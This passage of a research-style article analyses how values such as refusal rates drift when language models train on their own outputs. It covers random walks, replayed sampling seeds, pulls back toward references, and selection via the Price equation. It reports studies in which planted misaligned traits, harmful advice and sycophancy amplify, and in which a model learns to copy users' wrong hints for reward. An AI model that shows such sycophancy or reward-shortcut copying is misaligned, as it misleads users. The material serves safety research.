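Since larger samples mean smaller steps, a developer could try to bound the walk by increasing the sample size each generation. For the bell curve, the accumulated variance is s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), where n₁, n₂, … are the successive sample sizes. If the sample size stays constant, this sum grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the sample size grows in proportion to the generation number, the sum still grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

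Xu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of unbiased estimators, the accumulated variance of the random walk stays bounded if the sample size grows as any power of the generation number t greater than 1. If it grows as t^1.5, for example, the variance never exceeds about 2.6 times the first generation's contribution, but generation 100 needs 1,000 times as much data as generation 1. The theorem covers simple statistical models, not language models.

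Bias makes the requirement stricter. If every refit shifts the values in the same direction by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n, the sample size must grow faster than t² to keep the total movement bounded. If the shift doesn't shrink with sample size, extra data won't bound the movement.

To see how much direction matters, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a mean, both with the same average squared error in each generation. One averages 100 draws, while the other averages 200 draws and adds 1/√200, or about 0.07. After 100 generations, the unbiased version has a spread of 1 around its starting value, while the biased one has moved up by 7.1, with a spread of 0.7.

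### Break Step: when the same random numbers return

The random-walk account assumes that each generation's sampling error is independent of the last. It also assumes that the samples within a generation are independent, which is why larger batches reduce the noise. Liu and Han found that a common way of generating text can violate both assumptions.

The researchers started with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short passages from Wikipedia, and a filter for length and repetition kept 2,100 of the continuations. They used these for a restart update of the base model. To measure diversity, they divided the number of distinct four-word sequences in 800 continuations by the total number of four-word sequences in those continuations.

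The text came from vLLM, a program for running language models. For every word or word fragment that could come next, vLLM draws a random number, then writes the candidate with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A *seed* is a value that fixes the sequence of random numbers. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random numbers at the same positions for every prompt. Each continuation is still a correct sample from the model, but the continuations are no longer independent. In one untrained model's output, the word "in" appeared at one position in 262 of 800 unrelated continuations, where about five would be normal.

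Liu and Han compared four seed rules, which differ in whether prompts share random numbers and whether the same numbers are reused in the next generation. The table gives two models' diversity scores before training and after three generations.

| Seed rule | Shared by all prompts | Returns each generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
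| Fresh | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Fixed per request | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and replay caused the fast loss. Seven of the eight models, from five model families, fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with the replayed seed and stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Most conditions had only one lineage, but repeats of the same run differed by at most 0.017, and the contrast held for three models with a second seed.

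*Why replay gives noise a direction.* Take a word with probability p at some position, and call its random number x. Small values of x are lucky. If all prompts share x, the word appears at that position in about this share of the continuations:

w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all possible values of x, this share equals p, so if x is drawn anew in every generation, the word's probability is not expected to rise or fall. If the same x returns, it favours the same word each time. For example, if p and x are both 0.05, the word appears in 39% of continuations. If training closes half the gap between the old probability and the observed share, the probability rises to 0.22. The same x now favours the word even more, and the probability rises to 0.53 and then 0.74.

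In this simplified model, a word with x = 0.05 climbs towards certainty if its probability starts above about 0.011 and falls towards zero if it starts below. Reusing the same lucky number creates two resting points with a barrier between them, and chance has already determined which side each word is on.

The replayed StableLM-2-1.6B lineage shows the effect on whole phrases. The meaningless string "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 continuations before training, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. The change also reached the weights, since the phrase still appeared in 46% of continuations when Liu and Han generated text from the third-generation model with independent seeds.

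A fresh shared seed removes the consistent push but leaves a lot of noise. For a rare word at a given position, the variance in the simplified model is about a thousand times what 2,100 independent continuations would produce, so the batch is about as noisy as two independent samples. This may explain why some phrases still grew slowly under fresh seeds. In StableLM-3B, one phrase that was absent until generation 4 reached 14.5% of continuations by generation 8. Random movement alone can cause such growth, because when the shares of many phrases move at random, the highest share tends to rise.

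The effect of replay depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable words even more probable, replay made no difference over six generations, and both StableLM models lost diversity slowly with either kind of seed. The fast loss at the standard temperature may still have affected earlier research. Liu and Han examined the data that Joshua Kazdan and colleagues released with a 2025 study of collapse. The study's code gives one seed to a batch of identical prompts. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that one such batch produces. These duplicates don't show how much of the study's results came from replay.

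### What still moves with independent seeds

Some movement remained even with independent seeds. Over three generations, *perplexity* rose by about 33% to 100% in five of the eight models. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a separate model, here GPT-2-large. The continuations also grew longer. Liu and Han consider this consistent with the gradual build-up of errors that theory predicts.

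The rise in perplexity is weak evidence about direction. Ordinary text has low perplexity, so random movement away from it in almost any direction raises perplexity, just as a random walker tends to get farther from its starting point. The later generations are more informative. StableLM-2-1.6B's perplexity rose from 94 to 145 in three generations, then levelled off at 149 and 147, and continual updates gave nearly the same result. This could be a chance pause in a random walk, but a pull towards a resting point would also produce it.

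The other three models became incoherent within three generations, even with independent seeds. By the third generation, 93% of the continuations from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols. Its diversity score was still 0.996 because each string of nonsense was different. The cause of the incoherence is unknown, and the researchers did not test whether other prompts or training settings would prevent it.

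### From text statistics to values

None of these experiments measured refusals, honesty or any other value, and a value score may respond differently from a word frequency. A language model generalises from its training data, so a chance shortage of one kind of refusal might weaken the other kinds too, or it might not affect them. A short round of training may also move the model only part of the way towards the sampled share. The step of 0.0067 for 2,000 answers is therefore useful for comparison, but the real step could be smaller or larger.

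Replaying the same random numbers could affect refusals more than most behaviours. Whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words, so a shared random number at the first position could push many answers in the same direction. None of these studies tested this, but refusal rates in such a loop could show a trend across generations that came only from the seed.

A value score can also stay steady while the behaviour behind it changes. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found a similar pattern in an image model trained on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A refusal rate could likewise stay the same if a model stopped refusing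 clearly dangerous requests and began refusing an equal number of borderline ones.

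## What could pull values back

A pull, unlike sampling noise, requires something that stays the same across generations and affects every round of training. It could be a stock of original data, a fixed set of starting weights, a reference model or a bias in how the model learns. Each pulls values toward its own resting point, and some of those points are less safe than the developer's original model.

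### Fresh original data

The bell-curve example becomes mean-reverting with one change. In each generation, a share λ of the n numbers now comes from the original distribution, whose mean is m, and the rest come from the current model, whose mean is X(t). The mixture has an expected average of λm + (1 − λ)X(t), so

X(t+1) = m + (1 − λ)(X(t) − m) + σε

where σ is still s/√n. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation with resting point m and persistence φ = 1 − λ. With 10% original data, φ is 0.9 and the half-life is 6.6 generations. For s = 1 and n = 100, the spread levels off at 0.23, whereas without original data it reaches 1 after 100 generations and keeps growing. Even 1% original data stops the unlimited growth, but the half-life is then 69 generations and the spread levels off at 0.71.

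Only examples that bear on a value count towards its λ. If a developer adds 200 human-written answers to 1,800 generated ones, but all 200 are about arithmetic, the refusal rate still follows a random walk. If the added answers include responses to harmful requests, the resting point is the refusal rate in those responses, regardless of M₀'s rate. For example, if M₀ refuses 90% of harmful requests, the people who wrote the added answers refused 60%, and λ = 0.1, the lineage's expected refusal rate falls to 75% after 6.6 generations and eventually settles near 60%.

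If a developer reuses the same original examples in every generation, the persistence is the same, but the resting point is the average of those examples. With ten reused numbers in the bell-curve case, that average typically differs from the true mean by 0.32.

Keeping all earlier data limits drift but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the developer starts with n original numbers, adds n new ones each generation, and refits the model to all the numbers so far. The batch from generation t makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the data at that point, so the steps shrink quickly and the spread never exceeds about 0.08 in the example. But each new batch has the current mean on average, so a displaced lineage would stay displaced.

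### Restarting from the same weights

Restarting from M₀ doesn't by itself create a pull. If fine-tuning reproduced the tendencies in the data exactly, a fresh copy of M₀ would end up with the same value score as the model that wrote the data. The pull comes from incomplete learning. Suppose training closes a fraction a of the gap between the starting model's score and the score of the data. Leaving out noise, a restart from M₀ gives

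X(t+1) = x₀ + a(X(t) − x₀)

so the persistence is a and the resting point is x₀, the score of M₀. In a continual update, the starting model wrote the data itself. On average there is no gap to close, and φ is 1.

More data or longer training should bring a closer to 1 and weaken the pull.

Restarting from copied weights preserves a model's safety training only if those weights already include it. If a developer restarts from a base model and relies on generated data to teach refusals, each restart pulls the refusal rate back toward the base model's.

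### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Many training methods add a penalty that grows as the new model's next-word probabilities diverge from those of a reference model. In a simple version, the data favour a score d, the reference model has a score r, and training minimises

(X − d)² + k(X − r)²

where k is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at (d + kr)/(1 + k). When a model trains on its own outputs, d is X(t) plus sampling noise. If the reference stays fixed, the persistence is 1/(1 + k) and the resting point is r. A penalty of k = 1/9 gives φ = 0.9.

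Some loops use the previous generation's model as the reference, so r is X(t). The minimum is then X(t) + noise/(1 + k). The penalty makes the steps smaller, but φ is 1, so the score follows a random walk.

The choice of reference matters even more if the data also push the score in one direction, say by 0.01 per generation. With k = 1/9, the score settles 0.09 above r if the reference is fixed, but rises by 0.009 per generation if the reference moves, for a total of 0.45 after 50 generations.

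In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) combine the two kinds of reference. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on medical, then legal, then programming data. Each stage started from the previous stage's weights, as in a continual update, but the data came from existing datasets and not from the model. A safety score that averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without their method and to 85.2 with it.

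One part of the method penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts, relative to the model before the current round. This reference changes each round, so the penalty can slow erosion but cannot reverse it. Another part compares the refusal rate with that of the original model and adds 200 steps of safety training if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. This reference is fixed, but the rule does not correct smaller drops. The rule triggered extra training three times in 15 rounds of fine-tuning.

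Mixing safety examples into the training data at a rate of 10%, with no other protection, slowed the fall in the score but didn't stop it. The score ended at 64.8.

### The learner's own prior

A learner may favour some conclusions over others before it sees any data. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* represents this bias by giving each hypothesis a probability.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed what happens when such learners teach each other in a chain. Each learner sees data d from the previous one, adopts a hypothesis h about what produced them, and uses h to produce data for the next. After seeing d, the learner gives h the *posterior* probability

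P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d|h) is the probability that h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, choosing each h with its posterior probability, P(h|d).

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges to the prior. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, so that the learner produces data d with probability P(d). The next learner then picks h with probability equal to the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible data. By the formula above, each term equals P(d|h)P(h). The probabilities of all the data h could produce add up to 1, so the sum is P(h), and the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior.

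A chain that starts elsewhere approaches this distribution if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle. The starting data affect the chain only once, while the prior affects it in every generation.

With two hypotheses, the speed of reversion is easy to calculate. If learners switch from the first to the second 2% of the time and back 8% of the time, then in the long run 80% of chains hold the first. Any difference from 80% is multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.9 each generation. This factor is the second eigenvalue of the table of switching probabilities, and it has the same role as φ.

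The same result applies to a refusal rate. A common type of prior acts like c imaginary answers with an average refusal rate of m. If a learner sees M real answers, the expected rate in the next generation has persistence φ = M/(M + c) and resting point m. A prior worth 200 answers has the same expected effect as 200 fresh examples. With that prior, φ is 0.9 for 1,800 real answers but only 0.33 for 100, so the pull toward m is stronger when the dataset is small.

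Convergence to the prior describes how values are distributed across many lineages, and that distribution need not peak in the middle. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Florencia Reali and Griffiths linked this kind of learning to the models of chance used in population genetics. Some of their priors favour consistency, meaning that nearly all answers are of one kind. With such a prior on a refusal rate, most lineages would end up near 0 or 1, even though the average across lineages moved towards 0.5.

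In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) showed GPT-4 ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the chance of heads. They then used that estimate to draw the next ten flips and repeated the process. After 12 rounds, the estimates in most of the 100 chains were close to 0 or 1.

A statistical test classed the coin chains as stationary after one round, though the distribution kept shifting. The test mainly detects movement up or down, so it could easily miss chains spreading out in both directions. The model's weights also never changed, so the experiment measured a bias in how GPT-4 reads data within a prompt.

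The theorem assumes that learners choose hypotheses at random from the posterior, which limits what it implies for self-training. Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations. A learner that simply adopts the observed share of refusals is not pulled back at all, and its refusal rate follows the Wright–Fisher process. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for distinguishing random from deterministic choices in language models, using a similar estimation task.

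The theorem also requires all learners to have the same prior. Restart updates meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't apply to continual updates because each round of training can change the next learner's prior.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory with restart updates. In each of ten generations, Llama-2-7B wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those passages. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. One set of lineages began with natural text and another with artificial text that had very regular grammar.

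| Starting text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificial, regular | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two lineages shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which the researchers consider consistent with convergence to a shared prior. If it shrank by the same proportion each generation, its half-life was about four generations. But the natural-text score was still falling, from 0.38 at generation 7, so 0.31 is probably not the resting point. A single score with a linear pull wouldn't rise and then fall, so at least one other quantity must have been changing. Human text scores 0.43, so the lineages were not simply returning to the kind of writing in the pre-training data. The paper acknowledges that whether fine-tuning resembles random choice from a posterior is still an open question.

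### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fine-tuned models in general have *elasticity*, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pre-training when further fine-tuning disturbs them. The paper compares a model to two springs joined end to end, one for the pre-training data and one for the fine-tuning data. The same force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one, and in the theory a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. Pre-training data exceed fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude, so a small disturbance should damage fine-tuned behaviour far more than pre-trained behaviour.

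The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together. A self-training loop usually doesn't train the model on its pre-training data again, so the theorem doesn't establish that such a loop would pull the model's values back.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three successive parts of a dataset and saved a version after each part. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training towards the earlier version gave a lower loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different text, and some text is easier to predict, so this is only indirect evidence of a pull back towards the earlier version.

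A second experiment looked for *rebound*. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more safe answers scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and those with more pre-training.

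A fast fall that levels off fits an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, but the crossing does not, because if two models share a resting point and a persistence, the one that starts higher stays higher on average. What happened next therefore depended on more than the score. The second round of data also opposed the first, so part of the fall was just the model learning from the new data.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound works in both directions. Models that they had deliberately made misaligned also returned to their earlier behaviour after only a few steps of training on harmless answers. The initial fine-tuning still left traces, though. Among models whose scores were back near the baseline, those that had received more of this fine-tuning relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pre-training doesn't by itself explain these traces.

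Huang and colleagues also followed safety training with training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. Safety still fell, and it fell faster if the safety training had used narrow, template-like answers. The researchers had also trained every model on Alpaca before its safety training, which helped set the models' baseline. Returning to that data could explain the fall, even though it looks like a pull that needs no opposing data.

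Their theory has a consequence for self-training that matters more than these experiments. In supervised fine-tuning, they split the change in the share of aligned answers into a "driving force" from the training data and a "rebound force" from the model's current answers. In simplified form,

change ∝ D·p − D·π

where p is the distribution of the training data, π is the model's own distribution, and D is a weighting that separates aligned answers from the rest. The first term is the driving force and the second is the rebound force. If a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, p equals π on average and the two forces cancel. In this theory, then, elasticity cannot pull values back in a continual update unless the data come from elsewhere or a filter alters them.

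*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) supports this reading. It links reversion mainly to training examples that differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions, and a model's own outputs should contain few such examples.

Any pull towards the base model works against the safety that fine-tuning has added. Suppose a base model refuses 60% of harmful requests and fine-tuning raises this to 95%. With a persistence of 0.9, the expected rate falls to about 78% after 6.6 generations and 61% after 30. The score would then be stable, so a developer who checked only for stability would miss the drop in refusals.

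### Following deliberately planted traits

To detect a pull, an experimenter can displace a value and see whether it returns. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did this with seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, in the form of harmful advice
- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
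- misanthropy

The researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of one trait to produce a seed model. In each later generation, they trained the next model on new text written by the current one. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100, both for the strength of the trait and for coherence.

The study used three training methods. The first two were supervised fine-tuning on chat answers and fine-tuning on free-form documents, which imitate web text. Both used restart updates unless stated otherwise. The third was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which penalises the model for moving away from a reference model.

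A run counted as *amplification* if the trait score in any generation from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. Because one high score is enough, a long, noisy run has more chances to meet this criterion. The criterion also doesn't measure how fast a trait decays.

Amplification was rare in both supervised fine-tuning and document training. It occurred in 12 of 270 document-training runs: five with bliss, two with misalignment and five with NVIDIA pessimism. Small changes in the size of the seed set could reverse the outcome. In chat training, the lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each generation had 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by generation 6. Amplified models also tended to become incoherent, and one model with the lucky trait ended up writing little except emojis.

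Whether a trait survived depended largely on the amount of generated data. Traits often decayed with small datasets, but the bliss score stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples per generation. With enough data, bliss persisted for 20 generations. Incomplete learning under restarts predicts this, since more data brings *a* closer to 1.

The persistence is evidence against a strong natural pull. An "idempotent" loop, in which repeating the operation changes nothing further, leaves a displaced value where it is. A random walk with small steps would do the same. If a trait starts 60 points above the initial model and loses less than 15 points in 20 generations, any decay must have a half-life of at least 48 generations. The decay in the small-data runs isn't evidence of a natural pull, because the restart rule brought the initial model back in every generation.

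Roe and colleagues reran chat-training settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. They either kept the original seed model or trained a new one.

| Trait | Amplified, same seed model | Amplified, new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss, decaying learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
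| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual update | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Amplification may be more common than the total of 1 in 170 suggests. For hopelessness, increasing the seed set from 14 to 16 examples raised the seed model's score from around 5% to around 40%. A new seed model trained on the same number of examples therefore often lacked the trait, leaving nothing to amplify.

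With the original seed model, hopelessness amplified in most reruns but not all. In the original runs, scores either climbed to between 83 and 99 or collapsed to the baseline. This resembles two stable points with a barrier between them, where the point a lineage reaches depends on chance in the first few generations, and a single average persistence would describe such a trait badly.

Preference training with DPO amplified traits most clearly. In each pair of answers, the preferred one came from the previous generation and the rejected one from the initial model, so the data pushed every generation away from the initial model. With continual updates, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, sometimes to extreme levels. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely at all. Most of the amplified models still scored well for coherence, although their sentences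 became much shorter.

The amplification almost vanished with restarts. A constant learning rate with a large dataset still produced some growth, but it stopped after the second generation. Roe and colleagues concluded that limiting continual post-training may be an effective defence.

However, restarting reset both the weights and the reference model. Each round's reference was the model that round's training started from, so it moved with the lineage in the continual runs and stayed at the initial model in the restart runs. The simple penalty equation predicts a steady trend with a moving reference and a limited rise with a fixed one, even if the weights carry over in both cases. The researchers didn't run continual updates with a fixed reference, so the restarted weights, the fixed reference or both could have stopped the growth.

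Continual updates alone did not cause amplification when Roe and colleagues trained one model on its own documents without preference pairs. Continual chat training on hopelessness gave the same split between growth and collapse as training with restarts. These supervised runs without restarts come closest to a test for a natural pull, but the 15-point criterion counts only increases. Testing for such a pull would require measuring how quickly the planted traits fade when neither the starting weights nor a reference model brings the initial model back.

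## Selection and directed movement

A loop can also push values in one direction. In Roe and colleagues' continual preference training, for example, planted traits grew because each round's data favoured the latest model's answers over the original model's. This can happen without special design, because any filter affects every tendency that differs between the answers it keeps and those it discards.

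Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to borderline requests and refuses in 700 of them. A filter keeps the 500 most detailed answers. Refusals tend to be short, so only 300 of the kept answers are refusals. A model that reproduces the kept answers exactly will refuse 60% of the time, down from 70%, even though the filter selected only for detail.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a general formula for such changes in evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The trait level T is the average of s over all the answers the model could give, weighted by their probabilities. Training changes the probability of each answer by a factor

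ω = new probability / old probability

The average of ω under the old probabilities, written E[ω], is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. If an answer's score changes from s to s + Δs during training, the change in the trait level is

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ωΔs]

Since E[ω] = 1, the part in brackets equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s. This gives the Price equation:

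ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the *selection* term. It is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. In the example, ω is 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for refusals, so the covariance is 0.7 × 0.857 − 0.7 = −0.10, the same drop as before.

The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as whether an answer is a refusal, because the same text gets the same score whichever model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the network represents the same text.

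If every answer has the same score, the covariance in the equation is zero and selection has no effect, so a filter cannot spread a trait that no answer shows.

### Traits that rise with the reward

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a "hitchhiker" if it rises or falls in this way without being a target of the reward. They compare it to the floppy ears and curled tails that appeared in silver foxes after Dmitry Belyaev began breeding them in 1959 only for tameness. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. Another trait still rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

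They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model answered each question eight times, and training made the better-rewarded answers more likely. Each update is a very small generation of self-training, since the model learns from answers it has just written.

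To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score was the increase in how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. A score of 0 means the hint has no effect, and 1 means the model always copies it. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The score stayed near zero in models trained with no hints or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time.

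With four options, a hint that is correct 25% of the time contains no information. A hint that is correct half the time lets a model earn half the available reward by copying it, without doing any arithmetic. Copying was therefore a rewarded shortcut, so this case resembles the foxes' ears less than the simulation did.

Soubki and colleagues also estimated the covariance at every update by comparing the probabilities of the same answers before and after each update. The sum of these estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy, averaged over three runs per condition. This confirms that sampled answers are enough to estimate the selection term, but it doesn't test the Price equation itself, which is true by definition. The method also requires the updated model, so it can explain a change only after it happens, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting rather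 than forecasting.

A second experiment followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. Features that were initially positively correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. Both levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. A small penalty for departing from the initial model may have contributed to the levelling off, but the result shows that a constant reward doesn't guarantee a steady trend.

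Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

### Forecasting the push

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula that gives a forecast before the next generation exists. The *breeder's equation* is

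R = h²S

The selection differential *S* is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The response *R* is the change in the population average in the next generation, and the heritability *h*² is the fraction of *S* that the offspring inherit. In a self-training loop, *S* is the average score of the kept answers minus the average score of all the candidates. The counterpart of *h*² is *a*, the fraction of the gap between the starting model and the data that training closes.

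A constant S acts like the constant push in the example of the reference models. Under continual updates, the score has a steady trend of aS per generation, while under restarts from M₀ it settles at x₀ + aS/(1 − a).

A 2026 experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, shows how well such forecasts can work. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to prefer risky gambles or to produce insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer, and the two candidates it preferred most became the training data. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts and began the next round.

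For the gambling models, the value score was the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. The coding models answered three fixed questions about their own coding habits, and the base model rated how insecure the described habits were, from 0 to 1. The coding score therefore measured what the models reported about themselves, not the code they wrote.

Two quantities predict the selection differential. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores for a prompt, and the *agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences:

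S ≈ spread × agreement

With a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.5, for example, the kept answers should score about 0.15 above the average candidate. The full formula also multiplies by a factor that depends on how strict the filter is. For the best two of six draws from a normal distribution, this factor is about 0.95, so omitting it makes little difference here.

Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variation in the actual differentials. The researcher then assumed that training would move the model all the way to the average of the kept answers (a = 1). Over 340 rounds, this rule predicted the next score with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

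The researcher forecast whole runs from first-round measurements alone, holding the initial spread, agreement and mix of candidates fixed and applying the rule repeatedly. The average error in the final score was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. A no-change forecast is easy to beat when the judge often moves the value a long way. A better test would compare the rule with a steady trend or a mean-reverting pull fitted to the same first rounds.

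The researcher added noise to measuring the value from a limited number of answers, choosing which answers to keep, and training on them, in order to reproduce the irregular paths of real runs. The researcher based the amount of noise on the errors in those runs, so some resemblance to them is unsurprising.

| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total round-to-round change | 0.709 | 0.648 |
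| Changes of direction per run | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of final scores | 0.387 | 0.370 |

The simulation's 80% forecast ranges contained 89% of the real final scores, so they were slightly too wide.

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the candidates it compares, and each round of training changes those candidates. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others. A forecast that holds agreement at its first-round level cannot predict such a split. The runs were short and the experiment covered only two values, so it is unclear how long these forecasts would remain accurate.

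### Running out of variation

The value scores moved quickly at first and then levelled off. The no-change forecast had an average error of 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so nearly three quarters of the average movement happened in the first round. Fitting an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to these two averages would give a persistence of about 0.28 and a half-life of about half a generation. Selection can produce the same curve without any pull toward a mean, because it uses up the variation it depends on.

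Suppose a value score starts at 0.40, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.5. The judge removes the answers it likes least, and the next model learns from what remains, so its answers vary less. If the spread shrinks by 40% each generation, the successive pushes are 0.15, 0.09, 0.054 and so on, which add up to 0.375. The score after t generations is

X(t) = 0.775 − 0.375 × 0.6ᵗ

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a resting point of 0.775 and a persistence of 0.6 has exactly this mean. The variance across lineages can also level off in both cases because sampling noise shrinks as the answers become more alike.

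A score varies less as it nears the end of its scale. If a share p of answers shows a trait, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.50 to 0.1 at p = 0.99. Suppose selection doubles the odds of a trait in each generation, starting from p = 0.50. The share rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, with each step closing between a third and a half of the remaining gap to 100%. On the log-odds scale, the same movement is a straight line with a slope of ln 2 per generation, which shows that selection has not weakened.

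Once the score has levelled off at 0.775, two experiments can distinguish a pull toward that value from selection that has run out of variation. The first moves the score to 0.65 without adding variety. A pull would bring the score back, while selection would leave it at 0.65. The second adds varied answers that average 0.775. A pull would keep the score near that level, while selection would raise it again because the judge would have different answers to choose between.

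The researcher who ran the judging experiment tried the second approach once, in a run where the candidates had become nearly identical and the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the base model restored the variation, and the judge's preferences then moved the value again. This is good evidence that the value had stopped moving because variation was lost. But the added answers had their own average score, so they could have moved the value in the same way as fresh original data. A control run that adds the same answers but keeps two of the six candidates at random would measure that effect alone.

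In another run, the value had climbed close to the top of its scale with the base model as judge. The researcher then replaced this judge with a rule that always kept the least risky answers, which set the agreement to −1, and the value fell. So no strong pull had been holding it at the top, and the candidates must still have varied, because even a perfectly opposed judge has no effect when the spread is zero.

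### When selection creates a resting point

Selection can also produce a real pull toward a particular level. Suppose a judge prefers moderately cautious answers. Its preferences then correlate positively with a caution score when most candidates are less cautious than it prefers, and negatively when most are more cautious. If something maintains the spread of scores, the push weakens as the score approaches the preferred level and reverses beyond it. Lande's model of natural selection works this way.

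If a judge instead tends to favour risky answers when most candidates are risky and cautious answers when most are cautious, small early differences grow, creating a barrier between risky and cautious values. The runs that split by seed are consistent with this pattern, although chance changes in agreement could also explain them.

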